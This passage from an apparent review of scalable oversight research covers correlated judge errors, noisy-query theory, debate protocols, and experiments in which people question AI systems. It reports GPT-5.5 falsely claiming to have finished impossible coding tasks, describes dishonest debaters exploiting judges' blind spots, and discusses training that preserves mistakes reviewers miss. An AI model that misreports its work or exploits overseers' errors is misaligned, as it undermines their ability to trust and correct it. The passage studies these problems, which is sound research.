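Shared errors limit how much adding judges can help. If each judge is wrong about 2% of steps and half of those errors are systematic, every judge is wrong about the same 1% of steps. The chance that a 200-step argument contains none of those steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so adding judges can't raise the chance of getting all 200 steps right above that.

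Human reliability analysts treat errors by two people as independent only when they have a reason to. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) distinguish five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. At their "high" level, someone who normally errs 2% of the time errs about 51% of the time when a colleague has just erred. This is close to the example in which half of the errors are shared.

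Smaller overlaps in the judges' errors also lower the ceiling. When two people type the same data and a computer compares the results, the comparison misses 10% to 15% of the typing errors, according to research that Nakata cites. If judges shared only 10% of their errors, the ceiling for 200 steps would be 67%.

*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error. It leaves open whether pooling several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges or letting judges confer first would help. Weighting by confidence works if people are less sure when they are wrong, but they may be just as sure when they share a popular misconception.

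The same arithmetic applies to debate, even though the judge may have to settle only one step, because an answerer chooses that step. If people wrongly reject 1% of sound steps, an honest argument of 200 steps has an 87% chance of containing at least one that they would reject. A dishonest opponent who knows people well enough to find that step can point to it and win.

### Questioning when some answers are wrong

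If errors are limited in number or random, a well-designed set of questions can correct them with fewer questions than repeating each one would take. The mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam each proposed a game that involves such errors. One player thinks of a number from one to a million, and the other asks yes-or-no questions, knowing that one answer may be a lie.

Without lies, 20 questions are enough. Asking each question twice, and a third time if the answers differ, takes up to 41. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 are enough, because later questions can test earlier answers while narrowing down the number.

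Twenty-four questions are too few. The lie could be in any of the 24 answers or in none, so there are 25 possibilities for each of the million numbers, or 25 million in total. Twenty-four yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about 16.8 million.

The liar in this game may choose the worst moment to lie. Joel Spencer and Peter Winkler showed in 1992 that the questioner can still find the number if the liar is limited to a fixed fraction of lies below a third. At a third or more, he can keep her from ever being sure. If the errors are random instead, she can overcome any rate below a half.

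In *Computing with Noisy Information* (1994), Uriel Feige, Prabhakar Raghavan, David Peleg and Eli Upfal worked out how many questions are needed when some answers are randomly wrong. In their model, a *noisy decision tree*, each answer has a fixed probability below a half of being wrong, independent of earlier answers, even when a question is repeated. A questioner can still find one item in an ordered list of *N* with a constant multiple of log *N* questions. She repeatedly halves the list, checks whether the item is in the part she kept, and goes back a step if the answer is no. A judge who makes random mistakes could use the same method to trace a disagreement between two debaters.

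The number of judgements needed also depends on the form of the claim. It grows like *n* log *n* for an exact majority of *n* items, but only in proportion to *n* for the claim that every item is right, because the questioner can use most of her repetitions on the items that look bad.

For example, a company wants to know whether all 200 clauses of a contract are fair, and its judges err 2% of the time. One judge reads each clause. If all the clauses are fair, the judges will still call about four of them unfair. Each of these clauses goes to four more judges, and the company rejects the contract if at least two of those four call the clause unfair. This takes about 216 judgements for a fair contract, compared with 1,000 for five judgements on every clause. The company accepts a fair contract 99% of the time and catches a single unfair clause 98% of the time.

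These savings disappear if the errors are systematic. When every judge misreads the same clause, the four extra judges repeat the first one's mistake.

### When the people who combine the answers also err

So far a computer has counted the votes, and it makes no mistakes. In lectures in 1952, John von Neumann asked whether a machine could be reliable if all its parts sometimes failed, including the parts that count the votes.

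Take a part that receives three reports on the same yes-or-no question and passes on the majority view, but reverses it with probability *p*. If each report is wrong with probability *w*, independently of the others, the part's output is wrong with probability

*p* + (1 − 2*p*)(3*w*² − 2*w*³).

Each level of parts passes its outputs to the next. When *w* is close to one half, the majority vote multiplies the distance between *w* and one half by 3/2, but the part's own errors multiply it by 1 − 2*p*. The reports keep their information over many levels only if (1 − 2*p*) × 3/2 is more than 1, so *p* must be below 1/6, or about 17%.

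Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991 that this threshold is a real limit. If each part sends its output to only one other part, no arrangement of three-input parts can compute reliably when their error rate is above 1/6. William Evans and Leonard Schulman extended this result to any odd number of inputs, and the limit for five is about 23%. Evans and Nicholas Pippenger found a limit of about 9% for the simplest two-input parts.

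The thresholds matter for Christiano's tree of people who pass questions to each other, because people do the combining there. If each person reports the majority view of three others and errs 11% of the time, like the operators with graphic displays, the error rate at the top settles at about 17% however tall the tree is. At 20%, the rate for numeric displays, it reaches about 43% after ten levels and keeps rising towards 50%. It is therefore safer to leave people the judgements that only they can make and have a computer do the rest.

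### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Voting can't remove systematic errors, but a debate could be set up so that its result doesn't depend on them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. He proposes letting one debater overrule the judge on a fraction ε of questions.

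Suppose Adam defends a claim and Ben attacks it. Ben picks a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the human judge gets a marked question during the debate, Ben may replace her answer with any answer he likes.

If Irving's assumption is true, the questions people get wrong form one of the sets Ben could mark. If Adam's case depends on those mistakes, Ben can mark the questions and correct the answers. Adam therefore wins only if his argument would still hold despite errors on any set of the size Ben can mark. Irving states this result for debaters with unlimited computing power and is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

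In the earlier example, Adam claimed that most of 10,000 replies to complaints were fair, and 5,500 were. If ε is 2%, Ben can overrule 200 verdicts, which leaves 5,300 fair replies, so Adam still wins. If ε is 5%, Ben can overrule 500. That leaves exactly half, so Adam loses although his claim is true. A claim that *every* reply is fair isn't robust to wrong judgements, because Ben can defeat it by overruling one verdict.

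Ben's rule would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Ben, called Cliff, before the debate and asking it which questions to overrule. Like the copies in cross-examination, Cliff starts fresh for each question. The questioner can also test Cliff on random questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which Irving says could be very hard.

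### Which questions ε counts

A fraction of questions means little until someone says which questions, and how much each one counts. Irving considers two choices.

One option is to use the questions people normally get. People plausibly answer nearly all of these correctly, but trained debaters may lead a judge to strange questions that rarely come up elsewhere, so people could be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions but on most of the questions in a debate. Ben would also have too much power. If all the questions in a debate came from the same 1% of ordinary questions, he could overrule every answer, and an honest Adam would always lose.

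The other choice is to use the questions that debaters ask people. Developers can observe these by running the trained debaters, and Ben could then overrule only a few of them. But we have less reason to believe that people are right about nearly all of these questions, since a debater who gains from human mistakes has an incentive to look for those mistakes.

In the comments on Irving's proposal, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how an experiment could measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answers to compare with people's answers.

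Irving replied that more effort sometimes gives better answers. A team of experts with plenty of time could answer a sample of the questions, and the rate at which ordinary judges disagreed with them would give some evidence about ε. This method requires knowing which distribution of questions to sample, which he concedes is hard. It also misses errors that the experts share with the ordinary judges.

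Irving also suggested raising ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lowering it a little. He admits that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which debates still produce useful work, and that may be smaller than people's real error rate.

Dai's other objection was an analogy. A *halting oracle* can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. In the analogy, this oracle replaces the human judge, the debate is about whether a program T stops, and ε counts all programs equally. Only a tiny fraction of programs have any bearing on T, so Ben can overrule the oracle on all of them, and Adam can't win unless he can prove the answer without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply didn't address it.

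The analogy is strongest when ε covers a huge range of questions, as it does if all programs count equally, because this gives Ben more power over any one debate. If ε covered only the questions in the debate about T, Ben couldn't overrule them all. But Irving's assumption would then be harder to believe, because it would require the judge to be nearly always right about T in particular. That is much harder to defend for a person than for an oracle.

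### Training that keeps the mistakes reviewers miss

A human judge's error rate on ordinary work may also be a poor guide to how often the judge will err about an AI system trained to win people's approval. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that research by AI agents on how to make later AI systems safe could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents have no wish to deceive anyone.

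Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 kinds of mistake and reviewers catch 63% of its mistakes, as Panko's students did. If they miss mistakes at random, they catch each kind fairly often, and training can make every kind rarer. If they always catch 630 kinds and never catch the other 370, training can remove only the 630. The system then makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers catch none of those that remain, so their approval no longer indicates whether a piece of work contains a mistake.

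Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same problem, since researchers also want approval. They expect it to be worse for AI agents, partly because training optimises more directly for approval and partly because agents make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might put a secret test of an AI system's honesty in a file whose name reveals to the system that it is a test. Agents can also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

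This argument about what training will do is hard to test because nobody can count the mistakes that every reviewer misses. The examples from Bowkis and colleagues are mistakes that people did catch. In 29% of trials with impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a false report that it had completed the task. The testers could tell the reports were false because they knew the tasks were impossible.

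In most sciences, later experiments expose errors that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this may not happen in safety research, since people might discover that a system is dangerous only after they have deployed it.

Judges can also go wrong by treating related pieces of evidence as independent, even when each piece is sound. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before testing, and that a safe system passes each of ten tests 90% of the time while a dangerous one passes each 30% of the time. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about one in 59,000.

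If there is also a 10% chance that the tests share a false assumption, and a dangerous system would then pass as easily as a safe one, the chance that the system is dangerous is 9% after ten passes and still 9% after a hundred. More tests can't correct an error that all of them share, and the ceiling on voting has the same cause.

Bowkis and colleagues think existing debate protocols don't handle this well. The protocols split a claim into parts that settle it by a fixed rule, but here the hard part is deciding how much ten overlapping results should count together. One of their suggestions is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new results, chosen so that another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Reviewers would then have less to read and fewer overlaps to judge. But if all the original papers shared a false assumption, results chosen to predict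 their conclusions would probably share it too.

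## What a questioner has to know already

Even a careful judge can go wrong if she knows too little about the subject. Suppose a builder tells a homeowner that she can safely remove a wall. To question him well, she has to know that some walls hold up the floor above. If he replies that this one doesn't, because the joists run parallel to it, she also has to know whether that is enough to show the wall is safe to remove. A person may be able to ask the right question without being able to assess the reply, or the reverse.

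### Knowing what to ask

Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, describe a computing seminar for beginners in which the beginners asked few questions and the experts came to dominate the discussion. They suspected that people ask most when the material is slightly beyond what they know. To test this, they recruited 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers and spent 25 to 50 minutes teaching half of them three commands of a text editor. All 60 then read a manual for a different editor and said aloud every question that occurred to them, but got no answers. Some read an easy manual that began with concrete examples, and the others read a hard one that began with abstract explanations.

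| Average number of questions | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| Trained students | 6.5 | 19.1 |

The untrained students asked fewer questions about the hard manual than about the easy one, although more of it was new to them. But the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The largest effect in the table is that trained students asked few questions about the easy manual. On the hard manual, the difference between 16.2 and 19.1 is small compared with the variation between students, and it is statistically significant only after adjusting for how much each student talked in a warm-up task.

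The kind of questions people ask may matter more than the number. In *Question asking*, van der Meij found that when fifth graders had to work out the meanings of words, those who knew little asked fewer specific questions and more global ones, such as "What does this mean?" A global question would help a dishonest answerer because it lets him choose what to talk about.

In *Question Asking During Tutoring* (1994), Arthur Graesser and Natalie Person found that students asked questions about 240 times as often with a tutor as in a classroom, but that the number of questions a student asked did not correlate with achievement. The quality of the questions did correlate with achievement, once the students had some experience of being tutored. Students who already understood the subject would also have asked better questions, so this doesn't show that asking better questions made anyone learn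 more. UK AISI's list of open problems still includes which questions best help people tell whether a stronger AI system is right.

### Seeing what kind of problem it is

A novice may ask specific questions about the wrong thing. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a course in mechanics to group 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without solving any. The undergraduates grouped problems about the same objects, such as blocks on slopes, while the doctoral students grouped problems that depend on the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even when the situations looked nothing alike.

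In a second set of problems, a problem's appearance did not reliably show which physics principle would solve it. Some pairs described the same situation and differed only in the question at the end. One undergraduate put two problems under "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, though both required conservation of momentum. Someone who makes this mistake will ask about energy, and an answerer who had made an error about momentum could reply truthfully to every question without revealing it.

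Later research found a less sharp contrast between the groups. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that misleading similarities also hurt the experts' performance, and that novices could sometimes use the underlying principles. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh tested three introductory classes of more than 100 students each and found a much wider spread of ability among beginners than the original study could show with only eight undergraduates.

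### Checking a proof under questioning

Being questioned can help a person assess an argument even if she learns no new facts about it. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight university students four short arguments, only one of which was a proof, for the theorem that if 3 divides *n*², it also divides *n*. The interviewer, who taught the students, asked about their thinking and answered general questions about how proofs work, but never told them whether an argument was right. The students read all four arguments twice. The table counts their 32 verdicts at four points.

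| Verdicts | First reading, start | First reading, end | Second reading, start | Second reading, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| Incorrect | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Unsure | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The number of correct verdicts rose from 15 to 26, but much of the increase came from students who were unsure at first and had to choose by the end. Tossing a coin in the nine unsure cases would have raised the starting number to about 20. No comparison group reread the arguments without an interviewer, so we can't tell how much of the remaining improvement came from the questions.

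One student's change of mind shows how questioning might help. The student, KC, at first accepted one of the arguments, which assumed that *n* is a multiple of 3 and showed that *n*² is one too. This is the converse of the theorem. When the interviewer asked whether she had finished, KC went through the argument again, fell silent for 30 seconds and then said that it wasn't a proof. The question didn't hint at where the flaw was. But the interviewer knew that the argument was wrong, and might have stopped asking sooner if KC had been right.

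KC already had the ideas she needed to recognise the flaw. In an earlier paper, *Unpacking the Logic of Statements*, the Seldens argue that students who can't work out the logical structure of a statement often can't ask or answer the right questions about its proof. Some may not know there are questions to ask.

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eyes of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged six short arguments. Both groups spent about six minutes in total looking at formulas. The mathematicians spent longer on the words between the formulas, which contain most of the logic, and looked back and forth more often between neighbouring lines. One would expect this of readers working out why each line followed from the last. Unlike the students, the mathematicians reliably rejected the three arguments with clear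 mistakes.

### When experts disagree about a proof

The mathematicians in that study split six to six over one of the other arguments, which concerned the number *e*. One complained that it was unclear which definition of *e* the argument used, and another that the argument assumed a lot of calculus. Weber (2008) had already found that eight mathematicians were unanimous about only two of the Seldens' four arguments.

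Some of the mathematicians may have missed errors that others saw. But when Inglis, Alcock, Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos later asked 109 mathematicians to judge one calculus argument, those who accepted it usually still accepted it after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. The mathematicians seem to have disagreed about how much a proof may leave to the reader.

A questioner who asks two honest experts whether an argument is valid may therefore get two answers, even if both of them understand it completely. She would do better to ask whether a particular line follows from the lines before it, and what it takes for granted. (A machine-checked proof avoids the disagreement because it leaves no gaps.)

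### The feeling of having understood

One student in the Seldens' study said of the backwards argument that she could "see it better than the rest". People often judge whether an argument is right by whether they feel they understand it, but that feeling is unreliable.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. People rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question about each and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic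 Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result.

*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* points out that people seem especially prone to this illusion when someone explains something to them. A questioner is always in this position when she listens to an answer. As a precaution, she could explain the answer back to the answerer in her own words before she accepts it.

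Trying to explain a reply might make a questioner more doubtful without making her better at telling good replies from bad ones. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 831 people in total. Those who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. If explaining a reply lowers a questioner's confidence in everything, she can't conclude from the drop that this particular reply is wrong.

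### Judging the expert instead of the argument

Someone who can't assess an argument can try to assess the person making it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a statement *esoteric* if she is in no position to tell whether it is true and *exoteric* if she can find out. Most of what the experts say to support their views will be esoteric, so he looks for other evidence and lists five sources:

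- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- whether other experts agree
- how people qualified to judge rate their expertise, including through formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

The first source is close to what a debate judge sees. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the layperson has some reason to trust the first expert, even if she can't follow the details. But Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can also give quick, polished replies.

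Agreement from other experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman's example of agreement that doesn't help is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Similarly, passing more safety tests is reassuring only if the tests don't all share a false assumption.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a survey of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

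Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise, because a statement that only experts can assess now may later become one that anyone can check. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it does. If an astronomer repeatedly gets such predictions right, a layperson can tell, without learning any astronomy, that he knows something she doesn't.

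Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that it takes expertise to apply these tests properly. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Scientists have to rely on each other's work, so only someone who knows a field well can tell whether its members agree for good reasons or are following each other. In disputes over climate change, both sides can produce people with excellent credentials and accuse the other of having something to gain. Levy accepts that people use tests like Goldman's, but he thinks they do so to extend their existing trust to new sources. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will apply the same tests and end up trusting more of the wrong people.

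Levy's argument is most convincing for long public disputes in which one side has prepared its case for a lay audience. He notes that disputes don't usually last if a clear track record can settle them. Track records are still useful for many questions, including most of those whose results soon become visible.

### Fluent talk and cross-examination

Even experts can find it hard to tell from a conversation whether someone can do the work or only talk about it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans study this with *imitation games*, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and someone pretending to be one, without seeing either. Collins had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists but didn't do research in the field himself. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions in writing, and nine other researchers in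 the field tried to tell which answers were whose. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

Collins and Evans call this ability *interactional expertise*. It comes from long contact with people who have the real skill. In their experiments, colour-blind people were good at passing as colour-sighted, because they had spent their lives among people who see colour. People without perfect pitch were much worse at passing as people with it, because few had grown up hearing others talk about it.

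Collins's answers were good enough to satisfy specialists, so he wasn't bluffing in the ordinary sense. But such answers may mislead a questioner into thinking that the person giving them can also carry out an experiment or a calculation. She would learn more by setting that person a task whose result she can check.

Courts face a similar problem when an expert witness presents research to jurors who have no scientific training. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009), Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez gave 248 people eligible for jury service a simulated trial in which an expert described a study he had carried out. The study was either sound or had one of the three flaws in the title. People rated the sound study above the one with no control group, but not above the ones with a confound or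 experimenter bias.

Hearing from a second expert may not fix this. Lora Levett and Kovera reported in 2008 that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, but no better at telling flawed research from sound research. This was so even when the opposing expert discussed the first expert's methods.

Questioning can work better when the questioner knows what is wrong. In *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (2015), Jacqueline Austin and Kovera found that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped mock jurors take a missing control group into account. Control groups are easy to explain in court, because a person who has never heard of one can quickly see why it matters. But a lawyer who has never heard of them would not know to ask about one, and could question the witness all day without helping the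 jurors.

### What looking things up adds

Being able to look up unfamiliar words online doesn't make a questioner an expert. David Rein and colleagues tested this when they built GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the relevant field got only 34% right, where guessing would give 25%, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent an average of more than half an hour per question. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed.

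If people either work out an answer or guess at random, these scores mean that the non-experts worked out about 12% of the questions and the experts about 53%. Since the experts also got many questions wrong, a questioner who asks a specialist to check a very hard answer may get a wrong verdict.

The gap between experts and non-experts would be smaller on ordinary questions, because specialists wrote these so that a web search would not reveal the answer. For GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, the researchers kept only those that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong, which partly explains the gap there. The non-experts could search the web but couldn't ask it follow-up questions, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done if they could have questioned someone who knew the subject.

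Easy access to information may also keep people from noticing gaps in their own knowledge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people tend to feel they already know whatever they could get from a search engine or an AI system.

### Which gaps questions can close

The homeowner might lack only a fact, such as which way the joists run. She can ask the builder and then lift a floorboard to see whether he is right. If she can't check his reply herself, she still has a specific claim to ask someone else about.

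She might instead know that a wall upstairs needs something under it, but not have thought to check whether there is one directly above. If somebody asks her what is up there, she can go and see. The question could come from a rival builder or an AI system, and she doesn't have to trust either of them, because checking takes little time even if the question turns out to be pointless. But a helper who wants to mislead her could keep her busy with harmless details and never mention the wall upstairs.

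A missing concept is harder to supply than a missing fact. Suppose a homeowner asks a builder whether she can remove a wall, and it is safe only if a new beam can carry the load to the ground through posts at each end. If she has never thought about how loads travel through a building, she won't ask what the posts stand on. The builder can explain the idea, but then she has to rely on him for the lesson as well as the answer, and a misleading lesson could make a bad answer look good.

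Such a gap takes longer to fill when the concept rests on many other ideas. Miyake and Norman's students learned enough in less than an hour to change what they asked about a text editor. GPQA's non-experts had about as long for each question, but most of them could not make up for the years of study they lacked. If every reply introduces another idea the questioner doesn't know, she can keep asking without getting any closer to judging the first reply.

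The homeowner can hire a structural engineer and check the engineer's track record on earlier buildings. But she can't hire anyone to help if the answerer understands something that no human expert does.

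## Experiments in which people question a single AI system

If an AI system knows something that no human expert does, nobody can check whether a person who questions it reaches the right verdict. Researchers therefore study cases where experts do know the answer, but keep the experts out of the experiment until the end.

### The sandwiching design

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*. It needs a task that experts can do but neither lay people nor the model can do reliably alone, with the model's ability falling between that of the lay people and that of the experts. The lay people try to get reliable answers out of the model by any method they like, but without help from experts or expert-written material. When the lay people are satisfied, the experts grade the results. The aim is to find a method that works the first time, because people could then use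 it where no expert can grade the answers.

Cotra's example is medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a great deal of debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The test is whether people with no medical training can get only the good advice from the model, without asking a doctor or opening a medical book.

Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want a piece of software but know too little about development to specify it fully. But the design works only for tasks on which experts still beat the model, and such tasks become rarer as models improve.

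### Anthropic's experiment

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a first, simplified test of the proposal in 2022. They used answer keys in place of experts, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. One task used four-option exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many specialised subjects. The other, from the QuALITY benchmark, asked about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

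| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

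On exam questions, participants said they asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them too early. They also asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question and wiped the model's memory in between, which let them compare replies that weren't influenced by earlier ones. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic.

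The results were encouraging, but the experiment was small. Each task had five participants, and Anthropic left out the best one on each because that person beat the model without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. They trusted the model somewhat too much. When their combined vote on an exam question was 99% confident, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time.

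### How much the questioning contributed

Bowman's group suggested that cross-examination had helped, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found that longer conversations about exam questions were associated with worse results. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

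This fits a simple strategy in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise defer to the model. As a rough calculation, a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 57%, as the participants did alone. If she instead copies the model on the questions she doesn't know, and the model is right on 57% of those, she will score about 76%. The participants who questioned the model scored 75.4%.

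The calculation probably overstates how well the strategy works, since questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. The pattern in the transcripts could also arise because people ask more about questions they find difficult. So the reanalysis doesn't prove that questioning was useless, and Recchia and colleagues say only that deference may explain some of the gain.

If it does, the gain will disappear as models improve. The strategy corrects the model only where the person already knows the answer. Once the model also gets all of those questions right, its remaining mistakes are on questions where she copies its answer, so the two together score the same as the model alone.

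On the story questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its result. Participants hadn't read the story, so they could rarely know the answer in advance, but they could ask the model for a quotation and search the text for it. This probably explains part of the improvement from 67% to 77%. It is also closer to real checking, because participants could confirm the quotation without trusting the model.

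### Harder questions and more careful tests

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, with questions that few participants could answer from prior knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants got four two-option questions, chosen so that GPT-3.5's direct answer was right on exactly three. Participants answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The instructions described the methods that had seemed to work for Anthropic's participants.

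Participants working alone were right 55% of the time. After questioning the model they reached 69%, but accepting its direct answers would have given them 75%. The half of participants who had first read an AI model's arguments for both options reached 73%, which is not significantly different from 75%.

The longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* examines the cases where people overcame a wrong answer. The model's direct answer was wrong 192 times, once for each participant, and participants still ended up right in 72 of those cases. In 20 of the 72, the model had given the right answer when they asked it. In another 40, they caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining what it told them, so questioning exposed about one in five of the wrong answers. But participants also ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions where the model's direct answer was right,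 so they would have got more questions right overall by always accepting its direct answer.

In the second experiment, people had much more time and could check what they read. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 questions on the same subjects. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and estimated the probabilities a final time. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written for each answer to guide their research.

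The suggested questions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so after roughly 1,700 hours of research, participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted all of its answers.

GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. For these, specialists judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a lay person towards the right answer. Many would have taken a long time to follow up, and someone who doesn't know the subject can't tell which ones are worth the time.

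After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports an existing view. Several participants said they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable in that situation. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong one 30% of the time. Someone who finds nothing against it should raise her estimate to 81%, but she shouldn't treat a weak search as a strong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* similarly counts a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI replies. Judging a randomly chosen clause of a contract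 meets this test, even if the chance is small. Asking what a term means may help a person choose her next check, but a fluent reply shouldn't increase her trust in the claim.

Recchia and colleagues tested two simple methods on two-option questions with lay judges, and did not test multi-round debate. They write that their results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general, and that the bias may be weaker with better methods or expert judges.

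### Open consultancy as the baseline to beat

In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for an answer to a judge, who can question it. Researchers usually assign the AI the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes it therefore scores 50%, so almost any other method looks good by comparison.

In *open consultancy*, the AI chooses which answer to defend, as it would in normal use. A judge who always believes the AI is therefore right as often as it is. If the AI picks the right answer 84% of the time, a method that brings judges to 78% accuracy easily beats ordinary consultancy, but judges would do better by always believing the AI. In a stricter version, developers also train the AI to be as convincing as possible. This training encourages the AI to choose true answers if they are easier to defend, but not if the judge can't tell a good defence from a bad one.

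Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, classify Anthropic's experiment as roughly this kind of consultancy. They tested this method on nine sets of questions, with weaker AI models as judges. The judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer, so their accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong.

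Overall accuracy can hide a judge's failure to catch errors. If an AI system is right 99% of the time, a judge who believes everything it says scores 99% while catching none of its errors. Experiments on oversight should therefore also report judges' accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which an oversight method beat open consultancy.

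Broader studies of people working with AI show the same gap. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance when the person alone was better than the AI, and reduced it when the AI alone was better.

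Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI and uses AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 results. The other experiments didn't measure how well the AI did alone, so they can't show whether participants would have done better to accept its answers.

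### Leaving people the cases where the AI is unsure

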